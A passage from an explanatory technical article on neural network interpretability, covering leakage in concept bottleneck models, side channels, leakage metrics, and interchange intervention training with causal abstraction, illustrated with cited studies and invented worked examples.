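| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on X-rays, but raised it by 2 to 7 percentage points on birds. The joint bottleneck model also relied less on the backgrounds of the bird images. When the researchers pasted each species onto its own kind of background in training and switched the backgrounds for the test, the ordinary model misclassified 62.7% of the images and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%.

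Correcting the concept scores mostly improved the predictions. Replacing just two scores with their true values lowered the arthritis error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with a small λ, replacing the scores with the true values made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. In that model, f had evidently learned to use information in the scores other than the concepts they were named after.

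### What the decimals carry

Researchers call this *leakage*. Let C be the true concept (0 or 1), Ĉ the model's score for it and Y the label. The mutual information I(A;B) measures in bits how much A tells about B, and it is zero if they are independent. A concept leaks if

I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

so that the score tells more about the label than the concept itself does. This is possible because C has only two values, while Ĉ can be any number between 0 and 1.

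Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with a model that classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only scores for whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test data, so the true answer to both questions was always no. The true concept values therefore contained no information about the label, and a model relying on them should be right half of the time. The model was right 69% of the time, which requires at least 0.11 bits of information about a balanced yes-or-no label.

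Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran a version with the concepts "is it a 3?" and "is it a 4?", again without any 3s or 4s. The scores below are invented to show how it can work:

| Digit | Label | Score for "3" | Score for "4" | Both scores rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | odd | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0, 0 |
| 9 | odd | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0, 0 |
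| 0 | even | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0, 0 |
| 6 | even | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0, 0 |
| 8 | even | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0, 0 |

Every score is a confident and correct "no", but the rule "odd if the first score is higher" still classifies four of the five digits correctly. Rounding makes all five rows identical. In the real experiment, accuracy was 67.3% with the unrounded scores and 50.5% after rounding.

The scores can't reflect how much a digit resembles a 3, because g never saw one. They vary because a score depends on how far the image lies from g's decision boundary, so images that differ tend to get different scores. In Mahinpei and colleagues' data, the direction along which the images varied most was enough to predict oddness with 86% accuracy, and the score for "4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along that direction.

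These models used sequential training, so g had learned its scores without any information about oddness. Joint training adds an incentive to leak. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained models to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but gave the bottleneck units for only two of them. Knowing the signs of two numbers gives 75% accuracy, because the answer is certain when the signs agree and a guess when they differ. The jointly trained model exceeded 90% unless the concept loss had a large weight. Either unit predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

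Even a concept score without leakage may be based on the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied interpretability methods to the mapping from images to concepts and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

### Designs with an open side channel

Because a list of concepts rarely covers everything that a task requires, some designers add the *side channel* mentioned earlier, an unlabelled vector ψ(x) that the predictor reads along with the scores:

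ŷ = f(ĉ, ψ(x))

Adding a side channel doesn't necessarily remove extra information from the named concepts. When Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unlabelled unit to the model with the missing number, the unit did not reliably encode the missing sign. The two named units could still predict that sign, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

How much of the prediction flows through the side channel depends partly on what the concepts leave out and partly on f. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear f can't compute this label from the two concept scores alone, but it can if the side channel supplies "the first without the second" and "the second without the first".

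Finally, whether a model relies on its side channel depends on the loss. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* reports that models trained only for accuracy relied on their side channels even when the concepts were sufficient and f was flexible enough to use them. Their training favoured neither route, as in the two-path example at the start.

### Measuring what goes through the side channel

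The most direct test is to drop the side channel. The same paper replaces ψ(x) with a value that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average, and calls the share of predictions that stay the same the *sidechannel independence score*. If the score is 60% on 1,000 test inputs, the statistical bound the paper uses gives a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points either way, although the paper's own example gives 2.

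The score measures what the model uses, which a measure of information can miss. Suppose f gives zero weight to every concept and reads the whole answer from one side-channel unit, whose content could also be inferred from the concepts. The model would still get a perfect *completeness score*, an older measure that compares the information in the concepts with the information in the concepts and input together. Dropping the unit would show that the model relies entirely on it.

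But dropping the side channel can also miss a problem that a concept intervention reveals. In this invented example, a positive total means "yes", and the model has the concepts wrong, so correcting them should change the answer to "no":

| Model | From concepts | From side channel | Total | Side channel dropped | Concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | −3 + 1 = −2 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | −3 + 4 = 1 |

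Both models still output "yes" without the side channel, so both appear not to depend on it. But only model A's output changes when the concepts are corrected. In model B, the side channel outweighs the corrected concepts.

Corrections are also a limited test of whether f uses a concept, because they always insert the true value, and a side channel that carries the right answer favors the same prediction. *Concept embedding models*, for example, represent each concept by two vectors computed from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". The concept score weights the two vectors, and f takes their mixture as input. A correction selects the vector for the true value, so training with random corrections can reward a model for putting more information about the label into that vector. Corrections would then improve accuracy even if f depended little on the concept.

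Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, call this *alignment leakage* and found it on two of five datasets. A better test would also insert false concept values and check that the answer becomes wrong in the way those values imply.

A third approach is to remove concepts. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier result in which concept embedding models trained with up to 90% of the concepts removed identified birds about as well as models trained with all of them, so the named concepts can't have been the main source of that accuracy.

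The leftover in Steerling-8B, the language model with a concept layer, is also a side channel. Injecting concepts into this model also revealed failures that measuring the size of the concept layer's contribution had not.

### Leakage scores from 2025

Concept accuracy doesn't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models, differing only in λ, on pictures of simple 3D shapes. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When they replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, one model's label accuracy stayed perfect and the other's fell to about 33%.

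Their *concepts-task leakage* score turns the definition of leakage into a number between 0 and 1 for each concept i:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y))

where H(Y) is the total information in the label. A second score measures how much extra the concepts tell about one another. To validate the scores, they compared them with the accuracy that models lost when f received the true concepts. The correlation with the first score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 over eight datasets, while an older measure ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

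The subtraction can hide leakage when a model also predicts the concept badly. Suppose the true concept carries 0.5 bits of information about the label. A poorly predicted concept might keep 0.3 of those bits and add 0.15 bits about the label that are unrelated to the concept. The total of 0.45 bits is below 0.5, so the leakage score is zero even though 0.15 bits leaked.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by measuring what the scores add for someone who already knows the true concepts:

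I(Y;Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

They train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, and take the difference between their losses. In the example, this would give 0.15 bits. The estimates mostly rose and fell as expected in synthetic data with a known amount of leakage. A few were negative, which true mutual information can't be, so the result depends on how good the two classifiers are.

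In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) add concepts one at a time, starting with those least related to the label. At each step they train one linear classifier on the true values of the concepts added so far and another on the model's scores for them. The first few true concepts should predict the label poorly, so if the scores predict it better, they must carry extra information. The final measure averages the gaps between the two classifiers' performance and runs from 0 to 1.

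An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.10 on birds, 0.18 on 3D shapes and 0.41 on telling men from women in celebrity photographs. On the photographs, models that learned their concepts from a vision-language model's labels instead of human ones scored between 0.42 and 0.99. A model can have a low score and still perform badly. One of these models scored 0.06 on the 3D shapes, but its concepts were so poor that its label predictions were close to random.

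### Remedies and their cost

*Rounding* the scores to 0 or 1 removes the decimals, which reduced the parity model to chance, but it also discards real uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which one of the two labels applied exactly when nobody could tell whether the concept was present. Rounding lowered accuracy on this dataset from 99.7% to 51.9%. They recovered most of the difference, reaching 95.2%, by running g several times with random units switched off, rounding each prediction and averaging the results. The same method left the parity model at 50.2%.

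Sources disagree about whether rounding stops leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues treat models with rounded scores and independent training as free of leakage by construction, while Mahinpei and colleagues warn that rounded concepts can still be a problem. Rounded predictions could in principle leak through their mistakes. If g calls most 9s a "4", that error carries information about whether the digit is odd. An f trained on true concepts cannot learn such a pattern, so independent training matters as much as rounding.

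*More concepts* make a model less dependent on leakage. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons when part of the concept set was missing. Adding concepts requires more annotation, though, and accuracy is a poor guide to whether the added concepts are meaningful. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by cutting the space of digit images with random planes. A hundred of these yes-or-no labels predicted whether a digit was odd with 78.3% accuracy, and the corresponding decimal scores reached 92.4%.

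*A larger λ* gives the concept loss more weight. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, this reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and models with λ above about 10 often failed to learn the task.

*A penalty on the side channel* can leave accuracy almost unchanged. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* adds a loss for any difference between the predictions with and without ψ(x). In a linear model that classified whether a celebrity looked young, the penalty lowered accuracy from 84.94% to 84.75% and shifted the largest weights from unlabelled units to concepts such as grey hair. The penalised models also responded better to corrections, and they depended less on the side channel than models trained with the channel randomly switched off. But when f is too simple for the task, as in the digit-addition models described earlier, relying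 more on the concepts reduces accuracy.

### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real concept sets are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate and people won't use it. The main experiment keeps only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independently trained bottleneck identifies 47.6% of the birds. A model with the same 22 concepts and a side channel of 500 unlabelled units identifies 73.3%, and predicts the concepts about as well.

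The paper calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. The extra information must cover what the concepts leave out, and each concept's own information must stay in the part of the network that a correction changes. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the label loss that the model incurs when every concept has its true value:

L_int = average of L_label(f(c, ψ(x)), y)

Correcting concepts barely affected the model with 500 extra units without this term, but with the term, accuracy rose steadily as more concepts were corrected. The model with the term also weighted concepts much as the leak-free model did. Of the five largest weights for each species, the two models shared 4.31 on average, compared with 4.45 for two leak-free models that differed only in their random seed.

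This is good evidence that the concepts have some causal effect on the model's output. The predictor f was linear, so a concept score has the same weight whether g or a person supplies it. If corrections change the output, the scores from g must affect it too.

The loss itself does not require f to use the concepts, though. If ψ(x) contains the whole answer, f can ignore the concepts and L_int will still be zero. In the two-path example, inserting the true c into a unit that already equals c changes nothing, so every split between the paths would satisfy the loss. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under certain assumptions, minimising L_int maximises the information about the label that the side channel adds to the concepts. The paper hypothesises that f uses the concepts because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, rather than because of the loss. On a dataset with only about 20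 images per class, the experiments also included versions that randomly switched off 75% of the side channel, to stop it from memorising the training images and to push f towards the concepts.

A unit can also respond to corrections without representing its concept well. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with L_int and no concept loss, inserting true concept values into 22 arbitrary units. The network learned to respond to corrections, but the units' own values matched the concepts with an AUC of only 0.81, compared with 0.94 in the model with concept labels. Reading those units would often mislead an auditor about what the network had detected.

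The paper responds to the charge that leaky models are less interpretable by arguing that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete set of concepts. This conflates explaining a bird's species with explaining the model's prediction. Twenty-two concepts can't explain why a bird is a particular species, but if f receives only their rounded values, they fully explain why the model named that species, even when it is wrong. They no longer do when the side channel is open, because the 26 points of extra accuracy come from unnamed information, and an auditor can't tell from the concepts which answers depend on it.

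The defence is more convincing about where to put extra information that a model needs. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so joint training may encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then erases that information without knowing it was there, and the recommendation may get worse. If the information were in a separate side channel, the correction would leave it intact, and researchers could measure how much the model relies on it.

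## Training on interventions so that the structure has to be used

Correcting a concept inserts its true value, so a unit that already holds the true value can pass the test without affecting the answer. The test is harder to pass if the inserted value comes from a different input, because the output then has to change. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced *interchange intervention training*, which turns this harder test into a loss.

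### How the loss works

The method has four steps:

1. Write a *causal model* of the task, which is a small program with named intermediate variables. To add three numbers, the program could compute t = a + b and then output t + c.
2. Assign each variable to a part of the network. Here, t gets a single unit, s.
3. Pick two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. Run the network on the source and record s. Then run it on the base with s set to the recorded value.
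4. Make the same swap in the program, and penalise any difference between the network's output and the program's.

If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), the intervention changes t to 9 in the program and leaves c at 3, so the program outputs 12. A network that ignores s still outputs 6.

Suppose the network computes w₁s + w₂r + c, where r is a bypass that also carries a + b:

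| w₁ | w₂ | Ordinary output | Shape penalty (s − t)² | Output after swap | Squared error after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 36 |

As in the earlier two-path example, the task loss and the shape penalty are the same in every row, and only the swap distinguishes them. The swap also detects a unit that carries more information than it should. If s held the whole sum a + b + c and the network copied it to the output, every answer without a swap would be right, but the swap would give 15.

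The loss does not fix how s encodes t. The unit could hold 2t, for example, if later layers halve it. The gradient flows through the swapped value into the source run as well as the base run, so the network learns both to write t into s and to read it from there.

### What a loss of zero guarantees

If the network and the program agree after the swap for every pair of inputs, the program is a *causal abstraction* of the network. It correctly predicts the effects of those interventions while leaving out the network's details. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the idea into a general theory, which researchers have also applied to weather patterns and human brains. A loss of zero guarantees that the network and the program agree, because the loss is a sum of nonnegative terms, each of which is zero only if the two outputs match.

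The loss rarely reaches zero, so researchers report the share of swaps after which the network gives the program's answer. This share is usually called interchange intervention accuracy, or *swap accuracy* for short.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the measure with a network that decides whether two inputs are both true (1) or not. It outputs "true" if the sum of two units exceeds 1:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

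h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network is right on all four possible inputs. The causal model assigns x₁ to h₁ and x₂ to h₂. If h₁ is taken from (true, false), which gives 0.45, and h₂ from (false, true), which gives 0.5, the causal model's answer is "true", but the sum is only 0.95, too low for the network to output "true". The network had been relying on the small amount of each input that reaches the other input's unit. It failed 6 of the 32 possible swaps, for a swap accuracy of 81.25%. A single training update raised this to 100%. The update left the two weights of 0.05 unchanged, so each unit still contains a trace of the other input, but the trace no longer changes any answer.

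The guarantee covers only the chosen assignment, swaps of one variable at a time, and the inputs in the sum. With 10,000 inputs there are 100 million ordered pairs, so researchers usually test a sample.

High swap accuracy can also be uninformative if the variable is too close to the output. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested GPT-2 on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. Swapping the heads that write the name to the output gave the predicted answer 99.5% of the time, both in the original model and in a circuit trained to concentrate the behaviour. Swapping the heads one step earlier gave the predicted answer 64.5% of the time in the original model and 93.0% in the trained circuit.

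### The original experiments

In the first experiment by Geiger and colleagues, each image contained four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer: 0–3 meant the top right, 4–6 the bottom left and 7–9 the bottom right. The training images left out some digits in each position, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right, to test whether the network could handle combinations it had not been trained on. The causal model assigned each digit to the quarter of an early layer directly above it.

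One comparison method, which was close to a shape penalty, trained a linear probe to read each digit from its quarter and used the probe's loss to update the network too. Another swapped quarters of the images themselves and added the new images to the training data.

| Training | Accuracy, test | Swap accuracy, training | Swap accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
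| Probe loss | 0.0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| Swapped image quarters | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange training | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Interchange training and probe loss | 96.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
| Interchange training, same position only | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |

The probe loss alone made almost no difference to whether the network used its quarters as intended. Interchange training helped greatly, but so did swapping parts of the images, so much of the gain probably came from seeing new combinations of digits. The last row supports this. The successful version could move a value between positions, such as putting a "1" from the bottom left into the top right, where the training images never had one. Without such swaps, the network had the best swap accuracy on the training data but failed on the test, which illustrates the limit on inputs.

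An experiment with BERT more clearly separates the effect of imposing structure from the effect of extra data. The task was to decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, and the causal model had one intermediate variable, the relation between the sentences' verb phrases. Training on text with exchanged phrases gave nearly perfect answers but very low swap accuracy, so the network solved the task without using the assigned part as intended. Interchange training brought both accuracies close to 100% when the variable was assigned to the sixth layer or later.

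The third task was to follow commands such as "walk to the small circle" in a grid. When a command named a new combination of colour and shape, the probe loss raised swap accuracy from 44.3% to 68.4%, close to the 70.6% reached with interchange training. For new combinations of size and shape, swap accuracy was 45.8% with the probe loss and 65.2% with interchange training. A loss on what a part contains can therefore lead a network to use that part, but not reliably.

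The results also depended on the assignment. In the image task, using parts of later layers did not work, and in the grid task the choice of assignment substantially changed performance.

### Letters inside word pieces

Most tokens are longer than one letter, so a language model's input usually doesn't directly show how a word is spelled. In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used swaps to make a model represent the letters. They divided half of each 512-number hidden state into 16 slots of 16 numbers, one slot per letter, and left the other half free.

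One task was to reverse a string. With "abc" as the base and "def" as the source, the intervention copied the contents of the slot for "d" into the slot for "c", and the model then had to output "dba" instead of "cba". Because the letter moves from the first position to the third, the model has to represent "d" the same way wherever it occurs.

Models that read single letters were still better at simple tasks such as reversal. The models trained on interventions did best on tasks that combine spelling with meaning and context, such as correcting "actuall" to "actual" or "actually" depending on the sentence.

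The slots also gave the models a way to handle unfamiliar words. Huang and colleagues averaged each letter's 16 numbers over many known words. To reverse an unseen token such as "stressed", they fed the model familiar tokens and overwrote those tokens' slots with the averages for s, t, r and so on. They report that this made the models robust on new words. This could work only if later layers read the letters from the slots, so it is good evidence, from outside the training procedure, that the models causally use the slots.

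### Predicting blood glucose

Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, tried the method on a more realistic problem. Their causal model was a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for preclinical trials of insulin treatments. It has 13 variables, such as glucose in the plasma and insulin in the liver. They removed two feedback loops that the network could not represent. They then built a network with one module per variable and connected the modules as in the simplified simulator.

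The network predicted the glucose levels of 30 virtual patients from 30 to 120 minutes after breakfast. Interchange training lowered the average error at all four times tested. The mean squared error fell by 96 (mg/dL)² at 60 minutes and 128 at 120 minutes. But the results of different training runs overlapped, and there were too few runs for a significance test. With the unmodified simulator, none of four network designs improved on every measure at every time.

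The simplified simulator also supplied the correct answers, so a lower error means closer agreement with that simulator, not necessarily with real patients. Esponera and Cinà acknowledge that removing the loops noticeably changed the simulator's predictions, but judge the differences clinically safe.

The swap loss fell during training but never reached zero. It was highest for glucose in the plasma, in the tissues and under the skin. Because each variable has its own swaps, the swap loss, unlike a single score for prediction error, shows which parts of the causal model the network has failed to learn.

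### Effects from parts that should have no role

The original method swaps only the parts that have a variable, so the rest of the network may still affect the output. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a network for 3x + 2. In a version with invented numbers, part A computes 3x + 2 and is the only part with a variable. Part B computes x, part C computes −x, and the output is the sum of the three parts. The base is x = 1 and the source is x = 4.

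| Part swapped | Network's output | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| A | 14 | 14 |
| B | 8 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 5 |

B and C cancel in every ordinary run and whenever A is swapped, so the original loss is zero, but an auditor who trusted the causal model would be wrong about B and C.

*Strict interchange intervention training* adds a loss for parts of the network that have no variable in the causal model. It swaps such a part and penalises the network if the output differs from the correct answer for the base input. Gupta and colleagues used it to build InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers with known circuits, on which researchers can test methods for finding circuits. For 85 of the models, the causal model is a short program, such as one that removes repeated tokens, which a tool called Tracr compiled into a transformer.

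Gupta and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on 16 of the programs. Models trained either way passed all the swaps of assigned parts on the validation data. But in the models trained without the strict loss, several unassigned attention heads and MLPs also had large effects. In the strict models, swapping any one unassigned head or MLP changed at most 9% of the outputs and usually changed none.

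Mean ablation of single unassigned parts gave results that agreed with the swaps, but zero ablation of some of these parts changed every output in one model. The strict loss allows a part to add the same constant on every input, and zero ablation removes that constant. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely accurate, though they note that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

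In a harder test that replaced all the unassigned parts with their averages at once, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On one task with numerical answers, no output stayed within 0.05 of the original, although 84% were within 0.25. Some of this damage may come from the unnatural state that so many replacements create. But the training had swapped only one unassigned part at a time, so the others could learn to compensate. To discourage this, the team swapped a random half of these parts together when training 69 later models.

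Strict training can also fail outright. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add models for 30 more programs to the benchmark. After training, 21 of the models did not reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, and only eight were added.

The strict loss also requires a causal model that covers the whole task. If the program for a + b + c assigned a part of the network only to a + b, the loss would penalise every effect of the other parts, including the part that carries c.

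### The need for a correct causal model

Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, points out that the researcher has to supply the causal model, although much of what people want to know about a network is how it works. Training also imposes any errors in the causal model on the network. Esponera and Cinà warn of this risk, and their simplified simulator is a mild example.

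The causal model can be partial. The model for the digit task specified how the pointer works but not how to recognise a handwritten 7, and the model for BERT had a single intermediate variable. The networks learned the rest from data. This makes the method practical when people understand one step of a task well, but it leaves the other steps unexplained.

The causal model can also be a second network, so nobody has to write it as a program. *CAuSE* (2025) uses this approach to train a model that explains a classifier's decisions in words, so that the explaining model follows the classifier's internal process. The explaining model may then be faithful to the classifier, but the classifier's structure is no easier to understand.

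### Swapped values outside the normal range

A swap can put the network in a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is almost unavoidable. Suppose two units' activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first value from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They prove that enough swaps will produce such points unless the natural values fill a box whose sides are parallel to the units' axes.

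Such states are often harmless, because the difference may not affect later layers. But a swap can mislead if it activates units that are inactive on all natural inputs, and these units produce the expected answer. The experiment then appears to confirm a mechanism that the network does not use on natural inputs.

Training on swaps makes swapped states familiar to the network, so a swap is less likely to cause arbitrary errors than an ablation of an ordinary network. But it also rewards any computation that gives the right answer after a swap. A network could compare s with a second copy of a + b, use the copy when the two agree, and read s only when they differ. It would answer correctly after every swap, but its ordinary answers would come from the copy. Experimenters could check for this by looking for units that are active only during swaps, as Grant and colleagues recommend.

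Grant and colleagues also propose a loss that keeps swapped states close to natural ones. In the addition example, the swapped state should represent a + b = 9 and c = 3. The loss would pull it towards the average state for real inputs with those values, such as (4, 5, 3) and (2, 7, 3). In a test on synthetic data, the loss reduced the distance between swapped and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and swap accuracy stayed above 99%. They applied the loss while searching for variables in trained networks, so its effect on interchange training is still unknown. They say that a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden routes but does not rule them out.

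### Assignments that fit any network

Researchers also use swaps to find out whether an ordinary network already follows a given program. They keep the network fixed and learn which parts of its activations correspond to which variables in the program. Typically, they learn a rotation of the activations so that a variable can correspond to a direction instead of a single unit. Because a variable might be stored in a more complicated way, there is a reason to allow more flexible maps.

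Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any program that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The proof's most important conditions are that different inputs always give different activations in every layer, and that some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output. The map can then carry out the program itself, whatever the network does. It identifies the input from the activations, calculates the program's variable, and after the swap sets activations that lead to the required output.

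The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but their experiments also tested networks that can't. In Pythia language models with random weights, a flexible map learned for the task of naming the recipient reached 100% swap accuracy. With a rotation, swap accuracy came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with the model's own ability at the task. The flexible maps failed, however, when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the map's training data.

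The objection does not apply directly to interchange training with a fixed assignment, because the researcher chooses the units in advance. There is no map to train, so the network itself has to learn the structure. The objection applies when somebody evaluates a trained network by learning a new, flexible assignment. The concern is current because *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trains non-linear maps with interchange interventions. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be, but two of their experiments suggest checks. The same kind of map should score poorly on an untrained network, and it should still work on names or values that were not in its training data.

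### Cost compared with a penalty on shape

A structural penalty uses activations that the network computes anyway, so it adds little computation to training. Interchange training also needs a run on the source and a run on the base with the swapped value. Each training step can therefore take three runs instead of one, or more if it covers several variables or includes the strict loss.

The choice of pairs also matters, because swapping a variable between inputs where it has the same value can't reveal a bypass. For BERT, Geiger and colleagues sampled a million pairs, with 20 sources for each of 50,000 base examples, and tried to ensure that half of the sources would change the answer. Training a small network for the grid task took about a day on one GPU, and each InterpBench model took one to eight hours.

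Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) present *pyvene*, a library for programming the swaps in a few lines of code, although they say that its flexibility makes it slower and that large models will need more efficient methods. It is harder to reduce the human work of writing the causal model, finding an assignment that the network can learn, and repeating the training if it fails.

The two kinds of loss also work better together than separately. When the target in the grid task lay in a direction absent from training, the network produced the right sequence of actions 0.0% of the time with the probe loss alone, 0.3% with interchange training alone, and 14.7% with both.
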